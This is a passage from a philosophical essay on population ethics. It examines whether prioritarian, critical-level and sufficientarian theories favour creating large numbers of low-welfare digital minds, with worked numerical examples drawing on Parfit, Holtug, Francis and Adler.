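Holtug's remaining argument matters most for digital minds. Many people accept the asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. Holtug thinks this is too strong. In his 1999 article, he imagined the last inhabitants of Earth deciding whether to repopulate it, when about one in every 100,000 new people would be miserable. If happy lives add no value, the few miserable ones make repopulating the Earth worse, so humanity should die out, even if the last inhabitants would be equally happy either way.

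Prioritarianism implies a weak asymmetry instead. Happy lives count in favour of an outcome, but a life at −w makes it worse by more than a life at w makes it better. On the example function, the bad life counts e^(w/10) times as much as the good one, which is about 1.1 times when w is 1 and about 22,000 times when w is 100.

Some people will find the last figure excessive. It results from how quickly this function steepens below zero. The asymmetry hardly matters very close to the neutral level, so if every mind in a batch had a welfare between −1 and 1, total prioritarians would judge the batch much as total utilitarians do.

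A wider spread makes a big difference. Suppose that half the minds in a batch end up 10 units above the mean and half end up 10 units below it. A total utilitarian welcomes the batch as long as the mean is above zero. On the example function, the good and bad lives balance when

e^(m/10) = (e + e^(−1)) / 2 ≈ 1.543

where m is the mean. This gives a mean of about 4.3. At that point half the minds are at about 14.3 and half are at about −5.7, and their scores cancel out. If the mean is any lower, the batch makes the world worse, even though its total welfare may be positive.

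| Distance of each half from the mean | Mean at which the batch breaks even |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 13.3 |

These figures depend on the priority function. Replacing 10 with 5 in its formula raises the break-even mean for a distance of 10 from 4.3 to 6.6.

In the illustrative cases from the discussion of digital minds' welfare, a thousand minds at welfare 1 now score about 95, so creating them is an improvement. The batch with 550 minds at 10 and 450 at −10 has the same total welfare but scores about −426. It would be worth creating only if at least 732 of the 1,000 minds were at 10. A thousand minds at 100 have a hundred times as much welfare as the thousand at 1, but their score of almost 1,000 is only about ten and a half times as high.

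Total prioritarians therefore have a reason to oppose some mass creation, but that reason comes from the minds whose lives are bad. An operator could remove this reason by making the minds' lives more uniform, without raising their average welfare. Copies of one design doing the same work in the same conditions might already have quite uniform lives.

Prioritarians also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Suppose the creator knows only that each mind has a 55% chance of a life at 10 and a 45% chance of a life at −10. Some prioritarians apply g to each possible level of welfare and then weight the results by probability, which gives a score of about −0.43 per mind. Others apply g to an individual's expected welfare. If that approach extends to minds that don't exist yet, each has an expected welfare of 1 and scores about 0.095. So prioritarians who agree about the value of every possible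 outcome could still disagree about whether to run the batch.

### Doubts about growth in practice

Holtug acknowledges what seems to be a strong prioritarian case for population growth, but he doubts that very large growth would be good in practice. Such growth would lower the average standard of living well below today's, and some of the new people would probably have lives worse than neutral. Because resources are so unevenly spread, many existing people could also fall below the neutral level, and prioritarians give their losses extra weight. He also expects falling living standards to lead to theft, rebellion and war, even if governments tried to share the losses equally.

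He is writing about humans, who all need food and somewhere to live, so some of this may not apply to digital minds. A billion minds on efficient hardware might leave human living standards roughly unchanged. But if the hardware took electricity or land that poor people depended on, the losses would fall on those whose welfare matters most to prioritarians. On the example function, pushing one person from 5 down to −5 lowers total value by about 1.04, as much as nearly 11 new minds at welfare 1 would add. Taking 10 units from someone at 50 lowers it by only about 0.012, which a single new mind at welfare 1 more than offsets.

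## Whether prioritarians can decline to judge added lives

Total prioritarians prefer huge numbers of barely good lives because they apply the priority function to every life in an outcome, including lives that a different choice would have prevented. A prioritarian can reply that the theory is only about helping people who will exist whatever happens, so it does not apply to the choice of whether to create a digital mind.

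### Parfit's restriction to the same people

Parfit took this position in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012). He was responding to the suggestion that prioritarians have a reason to have children because people who never exist are badly off. Possible people who never exist are not among the badly off, he argued, and his prioritarian principles don't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. For those cases, he wrote, "we need other principles."

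The restriction also excludes same-number choices, such as picking one of two designs for a single server. It leaves only same-people choices, such as giving a running mind a better environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a looser restriction that allows any comparison between equal numbers of people. Nebel's *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* goes further and sketches a "person-affecting prioritarianism" for uncertain choices in which different possible people might exist.

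Parfit's restriction gives little support to the argument for leaving resources with humans. That argument claims that adding low-welfare minds does not make the world better, and a prioritarian who declines to judge added lives hasn't supported that claim. The "other principles" might be total utilitarian, in which case 1,500 minds at welfare 1 would still be better than ten at 100. They might instead count against creating the minds, but then the argument would depend on those principles rather than on prioritarianism.

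### Claims, gains and losses

Prioritarians also need a reason to limit their view to people who exist either way. The encyclopedia cites the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Shlomi Segall as critics of this restriction. Otsuka prefers to assess distributions by competing claims. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, explains that on such views a distribution should be justifiable to everyone it affects, according to the strength of each person's claim to a benefit. Otsuka and his co-author Alex Voorhoeve think this strength depends partly on whether the person is worse off than other actual people. Parfit replied that it could depend only on the person's own level of welfare.

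A natural reason for prioritarians to decline to judge added lives is that a mind nobody creates has lost nothing and has no claim to anything, so failing to create it wrongs nobody. But this reasoning makes moral importance depend on what people gain or lose between two outcomes, whereas Parfit's view was about how well off they are. It is hard to accept this reasoning and keep the rest of his theory unchanged.

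In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler (2024) examines what follows if gains and losses to individuals determine which outcome is better. The answer depends on whether a life can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Many philosophers think it can't, because someone who never exists cannot be worse off. Adler is persuaded by the reply from Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Holtug that an existing mind's life can be better for it than nonexistence. This doesn't imply that the mind would have been worse off if nobody had created it, since there would have been no mind to be worse off.

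If the comparison makes sense, a possible mind gains by coming into existence with a good life, and its gain counts. Adler shows that this leads to the repugnant conclusion, provided that numbers can measure welfare. Suppose we start with ten humans at welfare 100:

1. Add 1,990 digital minds at welfare 0. Nobody gains or loses, so the outcome is equally good.
2. Share the 1,000 units equally, so that all 2,000 individuals are at 0.5. Moving welfare from the better off to the worse off makes the outcome better.
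3. Raise everyone to 1, which is better for all of them.
4. Replace the ten humans with ten more minds at 1. The levels are the same, so the outcome is equally good.

The 2,000 minds at welfare 1 are therefore better than the ten humans at 100. Total prioritarianism fits all the principles in these steps.

If the comparison makes no sense, the results are stranger. Adding minds would make an outcome neither better nor worse as long as the people who existed either way were unaffected, even if all the new minds had terrible lives. Adler thinks this is too counterintuitive to believe. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid the question of low-welfare minds in this way, because the same reasoning would leave them with no objection to creating a million minds in torment. Parfit avoids this result only because he leaves such cases to other principles.

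Segall has tried to give existing people a special status without ignoring possible people. In *Equality or priority about competing claims?* (2022), he argues that the egalitarian version of the claims view fails when applied to the claims of people who may never exist. In *To be disadvantaged or not to be* (2024), he instead proposes adding up a population's prioritarian value and subtracting the inequality complaints of those who exist whatever happens.

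This would not obviously protect humans from low-welfare minds. A human at welfare 50 could complain about being worse off than a new mind at 100. A new mind at 1 would be worse off than the human, but its complaint wouldn't count because it need not have existed. Such complaints therefore seem more likely to count against creating flourishing minds than low-welfare ones. In *The Future of Equality*, Segall (2025) also discounts the status of merely possible people, which could reduce the value of both kinds of mind.

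### Holtug's mixed view

Holtug considered supplying one of the "other principles". The view he calls pluralist prioritarianism gives priority to the worse off among people who exist in both outcomes being compared, and counts people who exist in only one outcome as total utilitarianism would. When the two populations have no members in common, the comparison is purely utilitarian, so the view avoids the super-repugnant conclusion.

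Holtug rejects the view because it breaks transitivity, the rule that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. He gives a case with three outcomes, illustrated below with a human and two possible digital minds, Q and R.

| Outcome | Human | Mind Q | Mind R | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 16 | 2 | does not exist | 18 |
| B | 8 | 8 | does not exist | 16 |
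| C | 8 | does not exist | 8 | 16 |

The human and Q both exist in A and B, so the example function applies to both of them. B scores 1.10 and A scores 0.98, so B is better.

The human has the same welfare in B and C, and each outcome has one other mind at 8, so the two outcomes are equally good. By transitivity, C should be better than A.

In a direct comparison of A and C, however, only the human exists in both. Q and R count without priority, so we need a fixed value for each unit of their welfare. Suppose it is 0.02, roughly what the example function gives a unit to someone at 16. R has six more units in C than Q has in A, which counts for 0.12 in favour of C. The human has eight more units in A, which count for 0.25 because they have priority, so A is better than C.

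Mind Q has priority when we compare A with B but not when we compare A with C. Holtug points out that replacing total utilitarianism with another principle for possible people wouldn't help if a unit of welfare still had different values in different comparisons.

Digital minds create a further problem for the mixed view, because copying makes it unclear who exists in both outcomes. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person divides into two to argue against views that treat existing and possible people differently. He concludes that such views either face versions of the problems they were meant to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Such division could be routine for software. If an operator pauses a mind and starts two identical copies, we cannot assign a value to their welfare under the mixed view without knowing whether either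 of them is the original.

### The welfare diffusion objection

The philosopher Ingmar Persson objected that prioritarians favour spreading less total welfare over more lives, which he called the desirability of welfare diffusion. Francis illustrates the objection with two comparisons. Ten people at welfare level 49 seem better than five at 100 and five at 0, even though the total is slightly lower. It is much harder to believe that ten people at 49 are better than five at 100 with nobody else existing. In the second comparison, the smaller population has more total welfare, shares it equally, and is better for everyone in it.

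Francis thinks that Persson's route to this result is too quick. It assumes that prioritarians add up scores across populations of different sizes, when they might average them or decline to compare such populations at all. But he argues that prioritarians who accept Parfit's restriction still can't escape, because their judgements about the same people combine with modest principles about adding lives. He uses three principles:

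- **Strong Pigou–Dalton.** Moving welfare from someone better off to someone worse off makes an outcome better even if a very small amount disappears on the way. This applies only when the same people exist in both outcomes, and it expresses the core of prioritarianism.
- **Mere Addition.** Adding lives worth living does not make an outcome worse. It need not make it better or even equally good, since the two outcomes could be incomparable.
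- **Different-Number Egalitarian Dominance.** Take a population of good lives, all equally good. Suppose that a larger population includes the same people plus some others, that everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the smaller one, and that its total welfare is lower. Then the smaller population is at least as good.

The proof that no transitive ranking can satisfy all three involves only two people, Ann and Ben. Let ε be a very small amount of welfare.

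1. By Strong Pigou–Dalton, Ann at 50 and Ben at 50 − ε are better than Ann at 100 and Ben at ε.
2. By Different-Number Egalitarian Dominance, Ann alone at 100 is at least as good as Ann at 50 and Ben at 50 − ε.
3. By transitivity, Ann alone at 100 is better than Ann at 100 and Ben at ε.

Mere Addition rules out the last line, because Ben's life at ε is worth living. Prioritarians can't give up Strong Pigou–Dalton, so they must reject Mere Addition or accept that diffusing welfare is sometimes no worse than concentrating it.

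The dominance principle might seem doubtful for such small populations. It could be reasonable to prefer ten billion people at welfare level 100 to a single person at 100 billion, even though that person is far better off than any of them. Francis replies that the proof works with groups of any size, so we can restrict the principle to populations above, say, a billion.

### Why prioritarians find it hard to reject Mere Addition

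Egalitarians can reject Mere Addition by saying that Ben's existence introduces inequality. Prioritarians cannot give this reason, because they care about how well off Ben is in absolute terms, and his life is good for him.

Francis makes this precise with separability, the principle that we can ignore unaffected people when comparing two outcomes. Prioritarians would violate it if they ranked outcomes by average score. Adding a mind at 1 would then make things worse if the only other people were humans at 50, and better if they were humans at −10, even though the mind's life would be the same in both cases. Someone who cares only about absolute levels shouldn't make the value of the mind's existence depend on how well off other people are.

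If separability is true and adding a life at some positive level is ever worse than adding nobody, it is always worse. Suppose this were so for lives at 10, and consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Mind 1 | Mind 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alone | −0.01 | does not exist |
| Unequal pair | −0.01 | 10 |
| Equal pair | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The unequal pair would be worse than the first mind alone. The equal pair contains only good lives, so it is surely better than the first mind's single bad life, and therefore better than the unequal pair. But preferring the equal pair means taking nearly ten units from one mind to give the other 0.02, merely because that gain crosses the neutral level. Only a prioritarian who gave absolute priority to lives below neutral would accept this, and Francis notes that few people find such priority plausible.

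Prioritarians who believe in a critical level above zero would question whether the equal pair is better than a single bad life. Francis offers them a second proof, which requires only that there is some level, however high, at which adding a life never makes things worse. In support of this, he argues that a population of excellent lives must be better than a population of bad ones, which even believers in a critical level accept.

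Suppose that 100 is high enough. Prioritarians would presumably prefer two people at 500 to one at 1,001 and another at 100, even though total welfare is 101 units lower. By the dominance principle, one person at 1,001 is at least as good as two at 500, since 1,001 is more than their combined 1,000. So one person at 1,001 would be better than that person plus another with an excellent life at 100, which contradicts the assumption.

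A critical level therefore doesn't let prioritarians avoid welfare diffusion altogether. But this second proof concerns excellent lives, not minds at 1, so someone who accepts it could still deny that adding low-welfare minds makes the world better.

### From a proof to large numbers

The proofs show that some diffusion is acceptable to prioritarians, but the amount could be tiny. Francis gives a rough idea of how much they might have to accept. He expects many prioritarians to think it better to raise two people from 1 to 20 than one from 20 to 100. Given that judgment and Mere Addition, 30 billion people at 20 are no worse than 10 billion at 100, which he finds difficult to believe.

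His steps look like this if the original population is human and the additional one is digital:

| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans only | 10 billion at 100 | none | 1,000 billion |
| Minds added | 10 billion at 100 | 20 billion at 1 | 1,020 billion |
| Welfare levelled | 10 billion at 20 | 20 billion at 20 | 600 billion |

Adding the minds does not make things worse. Levelling then takes 800 billion units of welfare from the humans and gives the minds only 380 billion, but anyone who shares the judgement about two people and one will consider this an improvement. Under the example function, the minds' gains count for more than eleven times as much as the humans' losses. The function would even rank 11.6 billion individuals at welfare level 20 above the 10 billion humans at 100.

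Parfit's restriction can't block the levelling step, because the same humans and the same minds exist before and after it. A prioritarian with no opinion about creating the minds would still have a definite view about supporting them once they exist. If the aim is to leave resources with humans, it matters a great deal whether the minds already exist.

Prioritarians might resist levelling when it destroys the best things in life. Parfit held a view of this kind, called perfectionism. Francis replies that milder cases are enough for the objection. In one such case, ten billion people start at welfare level 100. They rise to 101, and a billion people are added at 1. Then all 11 billion move to 90. A unit on his scale is a year of life at a fixed good quality, so people at 90 still have plenty of room for great achievements. The final total is 990 billion, below the original 1,000 billion, so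 this is still welfare diffusion.

The objection also depends on the scale because we may have no reliable intuitions about totals if units of welfare come from a mathematical representation of someone's choices between gambles. Francis answers that we would then have no reliable intuitions about giving equal-sized benefits to the worse off either, which would undermine prioritarianism itself. His years-of-good-life scale also lets us apply the objection to digital minds by asking whether an operator with enough computing for 100 good years should run one mind for the whole period or two for 49 years each, wasting the rest.

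Parfit suggested, in a passage Francis quotes, that problems with adding lives needn't make us doubt a theory's judgments about other cases. He compared them to the difficulties with infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, which don't make us doubt theories that handle finite amounts. The encyclopedia calls this "quarantining". Francis thinks it is reasonable when every theory fails in the quarantined area. But total utilitarianism avoids welfare diffusion when applied to new lives, so prioritarians would be quarantining a problem that a rival theory doesn't have. This is a fair reply to the analogy, though total utilitarians face the repugnant conclusion, and Francis agrees that we have to weigh all such difficulties together.

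### The remaining ways out

Prioritarians could accept welfare diffusion, which Francis considers unattractive but not clearly worse than the repugnant conclusion. Accepting it may also have advantages elsewhere, such as giving extra weight to preventing miserable lives. But anyone who accepts it on total prioritarian grounds has to welcome low-welfare minds, and so gives up the argument for leaving resources with humans.

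Prioritarians could instead give up transitivity, or at least refuse to combine prioritarian comparisons of outcomes containing the same people with other judgements about adding lives. They could then say that adding the 20 billion minds is no worse, that levelling is an improvement, and that the humans-only outcome is still better than the levelled one. This would protect the humans in a single choice between the humans-only and levelled outcomes. But a government that added the minds first and redistributed later could reach the levelled outcome without taking a step that looked bad.

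Intransitive rankings also lead to what philosophers call value pumps. Someone who held Holtug's mixed view and was still deciding which minds to run would pay a little to move from A to B, swap B for C at no cost, and then pay again to return to A. They would end up with the original plan and less money. Committing in advance to one plan might prevent this, but they would then have to stick to it even when a switch looked better.

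A related view makes betterness depend on the available alternatives. Priority might apply only to gains and losses relative to how well off people would otherwise have been. According to Francis, Otsuka has suggested that Parfit would have endorsed something similar. If new lives can count as gains, this view's ranking of outcomes must either be intransitive or depend on which options are available. Such dependence is odd in practice, because an operator who discovered an extra option they had no intention of taking might have to reverse the ranking of the others.

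Keeping priority only as a rule of conduct looks more promising. Prioritarians would no longer rank worlds, and would claim only that people ought to favour the worse off when they distribute benefits. Francis finds intransitivity easier to accept here, since "ought to be chosen over" is less obviously a transitive relation than "better than". An operator could have a duty to improve the worst lives on a server without a duty to create more minds. But such a rule can't support the claim that adding low-welfare minds fails to make the world better. It also applies to minds once they exist, so it might still require humans to give up resources for them.

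Others might abandon prioritarianism for egalitarianism, which Francis considers reasonable. Egalitarians can object that adding minds at 1 alongside humans at 50 creates inequality. This would support leaving resources with humans, although an operator could avoid the objection by putting the minds in a world without humans. Egalitarians who want to avoid diffusion entirely must also accept that adding even excellent lives can make things worse.

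The last option is to give priority only to people below the neutral level. Francis shows that slightly stronger versions of Mere Addition and the dominance principle, together with the weak claim that benefits to the worse off matter at least as much as equal benefits to the better off, imply total utilitarianism for all populations without bad lives. For example, three people at 10, 20 and 30 must be as good as one person at 60. By dominance, the one person is at least as good as the three. The three are at least as good as one person at 60 and two at 0, because they result from moving welfare from the person at 60 to the other two. One person at 60 and two at 0 are at least as good as the one person alone, because adding neutral lives doesn't make things worse. All three outcomes are therefore equally good.

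These principles allow extra weight on bad lives, and Francis thinks the neutral level is a less arbitrary place to stop giving priority than any threshold above it. If priority stops there, the view agrees with total utilitarianism about minds whose lives are all slightly good, but can disagree when some lives are bad. The earlier batch of 550 minds at 10 and 450 at −10 has positive total welfare, but creating it makes the world worse if each unit below neutral counts for more than about 1.22 units above it.

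## Prioritarianism with a critical level

Total prioritarians count a mind at welfare 1 as a small improvement because they measure every life from the neutral level. They could start from somewhere higher. On this version, adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a critical level l, and the value of an outcome is

V = [g(w₁) − g(l)] + [g(w₂) − g(l)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(l)]

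The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the utilitarian form, which sums w − l, in 1984. They developed it with Walter Bossert over the next two decades, including in *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* (1997), which they wrote with technologies such as birth control and genetic screening in mind. In *Future Generations* (2009), Adler gives the prioritarian formula and credits them with the idea of a critical level.

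Populations of equal size rank as before, but an extra life now raises total value only if its g(w) exceeds g(l). In the table, l is 10 and the example function is g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10).

| Welfare of the added mind | Value added, total prioritarianism | Value added, critical level of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | −1.718 | −2.350 |
| 1 | 0.095 | −0.537 |
| 5 | 0.393 | −0.239 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.667 | 0.035 |
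| 100 | 1.000 | 0.368 |

With a critical level, adding a mind at welfare 5 lowers the value of the world by 0.24. Critical-level prioritarians therefore object to creating minds whose lives are all slightly good, unlike total prioritarians and prioritarians who decline to judge added lives. They can support the claim that adding low-welfare minds doesn't make the world better. Creating a thousand minds at 1 lowers value by 537, and creating the batch with 550 minds at 10 and 450 at −10 lowers it by 1,058. Creating a thousand minds at 100 still raises it by 368.

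A critical level also changes the advice to the operator whose server produces one unit of welfare a year for 80 years. Total prioritarians prefer to delete the mind every year and start a new one. With a critical level of 10, those 80 short lives lower value by 43, while running one mind for all 80 years raises it by 0.37. The best plan is to run four minds for 20 years each, which raises value by 0.93. So critical-level prioritarians would still favour some replacement, other things being equal, but not rapid turnover.

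### When a miserable mind is the better addition

If adding a good life can make the world worse, adding enough good lives can make it worse than adding one bad life would. Adding a mind at 9 lowers value by 0.0387, and adding a mind at −10 lowers it by 2.350. Adding one mind at −10 is therefore better than adding 61 minds at 9, even though the lives of all 61 are good for them. This is an instance of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion.

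The closer the good lives are to neutral, the fewer of them it takes to make a worse addition than one bad life. Adding five minds at 1 is worse than adding one mind at −10. Digital minds could also be created in very large numbers. Adding a billion minds at 1 lowers value by about 537 million. Adding 3.5 million minds at −50, deep in misery, lowers it by about 518 million, so it would be better to add them instead.

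The same is true when nobody else exists, so a world containing only the mind at −10 ranks above a world containing only the 61 minds at 9. Adler considers this a serious drawback, since the mind at −10 has a life worse than nonexistence, while the 61 minds at 9 all have lives better than nonexistence.

Giving priority to the worse off softens the conclusion but doesn't avoid it, because adding one bad mind is still better than adding a large enough number of slightly good ones. For a mind at −10 to be the better addition, prioritarians using the example function need the alternative to be 61 minds at 9, while critical-level utilitarians with the same level need only 21. For a mind at −50, prioritarians need 276 minds at 1, and critical-level utilitarians need seven.

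Defenders can point out that adding nobody is better than either option, so a critical-level prioritarian who is free to leave the server switched off will never create the miserable mind. This helps in practice, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two additions any easier to believe, and it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two projects that will each create minds.

The economist Sreenivasan Subramanian, writing in *Ethics, Economics and Common Goods* (2023), defends critical levels more directly. He argues that the sadistic conclusion is less of a threat than it appears, because the way the problem is posed suggests a natural compromise. He is more worried that critical-level theories give undue power to the best-off or worst-off members of a population, which he calls despotism.

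The example function shows how much weight the worst off could have. With the critical level at 10, no life can add more than 0.368, so offsetting one mind at −50 takes at least 403 other minds, however happy they are. Under total prioritarianism, it takes at least 148. An upper limit on g prevents the opposite problem, in which one very good life counts for too much. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, argues that critical levels alone place no limit on the value of a single life, so one sufficiently wonderful life could outrank any population. He recommends a priority function with an upper limit. On the example function, 11 minds at 11 outweigh any single life, however good.

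### The repugnant conclusion at a higher level

No number of minds at welfare level 1 can now outrank 10 billion people at 100, because each mind falls below the critical level and so lowers its population's total. But 106 billion minds at 11 can, with a total score of 3.71 billion against 3.68 billion for the people.

Total prioritarians reached the same result with 106 billion minds at 1, and the match is no accident. For the example function,

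g(w) − g(l) = e^(−l/10) × g(w − l)

so applying a critical level of l is the same as subtracting l from everyone's welfare and then ranking outcomes as a total prioritarian would. Other priority functions don't shift so neatly, but on any of them enough lives just above the critical level will outrank any population of excellent lives.

The next table shows how many billions of minds it takes to match the 10 billion people.

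| Welfare of each mind | Prioritarians with a critical level of 10 | Total utilitarians |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No number is enough | 1,000 |
| 11 | 105.1 | 90.9 |
| 15 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 50 |

Critical-level prioritarians are stricter than total utilitarians about minds below the level or barely above it. But when the new minds would have a welfare of about 11.2 or more, they are more willing to replace excellent lives with a larger number of mediocre ones. They would prefer 26 billion minds at 15 to the 10 billion people, even though total welfare would fall from 1,000 billion to 390 billion. This is an example of welfare diffusion, which, as Francis argues, prioritarians are implicitly committed to accepting. If designers could make minds at 15 as cheaply as minds at 1, adopting a critical level would do little to discourage mass creation.

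A defender will say that lives at 11 aren't poor lives. If the level is well chosen, anyone above it has a decent life, and it is respectable to prefer a great many decent lives to fewer excellent ones. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, accepts that this makes the preference easier to believe. But the higher the level, the better a life can be and still make the world worse when added, so the sadistic conclusion becomes harder to believe.

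| Critical level | Welfare at which 106 billion minds outrank 10 billion people at 100 | Minds at 1 needed to be a worse addition than one mind at −10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 20 | 21 | 4 |

If the critical level is 2, it takes more minds to produce the sadistic conclusion, but the 106 billion have lives at welfare 3, which is close to the original repugnant conclusion. If the critical level is 20, the 106 billion have fairly good lives, but so do the minds at 19, whose existence supposedly makes the world worse.

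Thornley also objects to how much depends on a tiny difference. He imagines long lives of great joys and terrible lows that differ only by the pain of a hangnail. If the hangnail lowers a life from just above the critical level to just below it, one life without the hangnail is better than any number of lives with it. For digital minds, the difference could be a few seconds of running time. Adding one mind at 10.01 would be better than adding a trillion at 9.99. He makes these objections to the utilitarian version but notes that they apply equally to prioritarian ones.

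### What could justify a particular level

Adler suggests choosing the critical level by reflecting on hypothetical cases, much as prioritarians choose how sharply g should curve. The difficulty, as the table above shows, is that different cases lead to different levels. Someone who considers huge crowds of mediocre lives will want a high level, while someone who considers the sadistic conclusion will want a level near zero.

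Because the critical level applies to lifetime welfare, it also counts against creating lives that are short but delightful. If a good year is worth one unit, a mind needs more than ten good years to exceed a level of 10. Creating a copy that runs happily for a week and then stops makes the world worse by almost as much as creating a neutral life would. People who find a level of 10 plausible may be picturing a long, dull human life, and they might not accept that level for the copy.

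Another question is whether digital minds should have the same critical level as humans. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, discuss the parallel question for animals. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had assumed a higher level for humans because humans can care about their past and future and so lead integrated lives. Others have appealed to humans' longer natural lifespan. Cato and Ishida reply that a biological fact can't establish a moral claim without support from something like perfectionism, the view that exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind has moral value.

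Cato and Ishida's results suggest that separate critical levels for humans and digital minds would be awkward whichever group had the lower one. Suppose the level were 10 for humans and 2 for digital minds. About 48 billion digital minds at 3 would then outrank 10 billion humans at 100. Adding a human life at 5 would also make the world worse, while adding a digital life at 5 would make it better, even though both lives would be equally good for those living them. Reversing the levels would protect humans from being outranked by barely good digital lives, but Cato and Ishida find that it leads to a sadistic conclusion across species. Always ranking human lives first would avoid both problems, but they regard that as speciesist. Some sufficientarians use both a critical level and a sufficiency threshold, so they have to justify two numbers.

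Whatever critical level they choose, critical-level prioritarians have to explain how a life that is good for the mind living it and harms nobody else can make the world worse. This is especially hard for Adler, who bases prioritarianism on individuals' claims to welfare. He tentatively holds that existence can benefit someone, which would give each low-welfare mind a small claim in favour of the outcome that includes it. He sees no reason why enough of these claims couldn't outweigh a well-off population's claims against losing most of its welfare. He sets out the critical-level formula, but then suggests that it may be best to return to total prioritarianism and accept the repugnant conclusion.

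He concedes that people who judge worlds impersonally, rather than by what is good for their inhabitants, may see things differently. A world full of barely good lives may seem squalid to them, however many lives it has. This is probably the most natural basis for a critical level, but it is a judgement about what a world should be like and has little to do with priority for the worse off.

### A range of levels

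Many people think that adding someone to the world is usually neither good nor bad in itself. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) asks whether any existing theory can accommodate this view. A single critical level accommodates it badly, because only lives at exactly that level are neutral. Broome had also complained in 1992 that a single level is hard to identify and justify. Bossert and colleagues recount that Blackorby and Donaldson responded by replacing the single level with an interval.

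In the prioritarian version, one outcome is at least as good as another if the critical-level formula ranks it at least as high for every level in the range. If the formula ranks one outcome higher at some levels and lower at others, neither outcome is better, and the two are not equally good.

If the critical levels range from 0 to 10, a new mind at 5 adds 0.393 measured from 0 and subtracts 0.239 measured from 10, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. The worlds with and without the mind can't be equally good, because adding a mind at 6 instead would also make the world neither better nor worse, yet a world with the mind at 6 is better than a world with the mind at 5. Some philosophers think the outcomes are incomparable, and others think it is indeterminate which is better.

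Bossert and colleagues show that two definitions often treated as equivalent give different results at the ends of the range. If the formula has to rank an outcome at least as high at every level in the range, as above, adding a mind at exactly 0 makes the world worse. If an outcome is better only when the formula ranks it strictly higher at every level, adding the same mind makes the world neither better nor worse.

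With this range, adding one mind at −10 is no longer better than adding five minds at 1. But it is not worse either, which is still hard to believe. Similarly, 106 billion minds at 1 are neither better nor worse than 10 billion people at 100. The repugnant conclusion returns in full for minds at 11, because they are above the whole range.

If most new digital minds would have a welfare between 0 and 10, adding them would not make the world better, which supports the argument for leaving resources with humans. But adding them would not make the world worse either, so the theory gives no reason to prevent it.

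It may not even give a reason to protect humans from the side effects. If the welfare of 10 billion humans falls from 50 to 20 and nothing else changes, the outcome is clearly worse. But if 3.3 billion minds at 5 come into existence at the same time, the combined change is not worse, because measured from 0 the new minds more than make up for the loss. Similarly, if the humans rise from 20 to 50 while 5.4 billion minds at 5 come into existence, the combined change is not better.

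Thornley, following Broome, calls this kind of neutrality greedy and gives an extreme case. On some versions of the theory, adding enough lives with a little happiness and nothing bad to a wonderful population makes the result no better than a terrible population. On the example function, 10 billion people at 100 together with a million billion minds at 5 are not better than 10 billion people at −100. Some philosophers accept greedy neutrality. A government that accepted it would need some other basis, such as existing people's rights, for deciding whether it may create a large digital population that would make them worse off.

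### Average prioritarianism and Brown's revisions

Average prioritarians divide the sum of scores by the number of individuals. They avoid the repugnant conclusion because adding minds with welfare 1 to a world of people with welfare 100 lowers the average score. In effect, the critical level varies with everyone else's welfare.

Adler rejects this for two reasons. It violates separability, since people whom a choice doesn't affect can change the verdict, and it can count adding a bad life as an improvement. An operator running one mind at −20 could raise the average score from −6.39 to −4.05 by creating a second mind at −10, without helping the first. A fixed critical level at or above zero never has this result.

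Brown rejects the simplest prioritarian formula for populations of different sizes but considers several revised formulas more promising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his challenge concerns applying prioritarianism to positive and negative welfare together.

If the problem comes from using one curve on both sides of the neutral level, a critical level is probably the wrong fix, because subtracting g(l) lowers every life's score by the same amount without changing the curve. A prioritarian could instead change the curve, for example by giving extra weight only to welfare below zero. Adding minds at welfare level 1 would then once again improve a population, as it does under total utilitarianism.

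## Sufficientarianism that counts only shortfalls

A critical level makes a mind at welfare 1 count against an outcome, but minds above the level still count in its favour, so enough minds at welfare 11 can outrank any population of excellent lives. Sufficientarians can avoid this by giving no weight to welfare above the threshold. The political philosopher Robert Huseby defended such a view in 2012, on which welfare matters only where it falls short of enough. Other sufficientarian views count welfare differently, and some would favour creating vast numbers of digital minds.

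### Three ways to value having enough

The modern discussion started with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in the 1980s. As Zameska (2020) recounts, he thought that inequality has no moral importance among people who all have enough. Philosophers usually take him to want as many people as possible to have enough. This is the same as wanting as few people as possible to fall short if the population is fixed. But the two aims differ if the population can change, because creating a mind that has enough adds to the number who have enough without reducing the number who fall short.

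Suppose the threshold θ is 10. If we maximise the number who have enough, 10 billion people at welfare 100 are exactly as good as 10 billion minds at 10, and adding one more mind makes the population of minds better. Total utilitarians would need more than 100 billion minds at 10 to prefer the minds, and total prioritarians using the example function would need more than about 15.8 billion. A government that followed Frankfurt's count could cut every human's welfare from 100 to 10 to fund more minds, since nobody would fall below the threshold.

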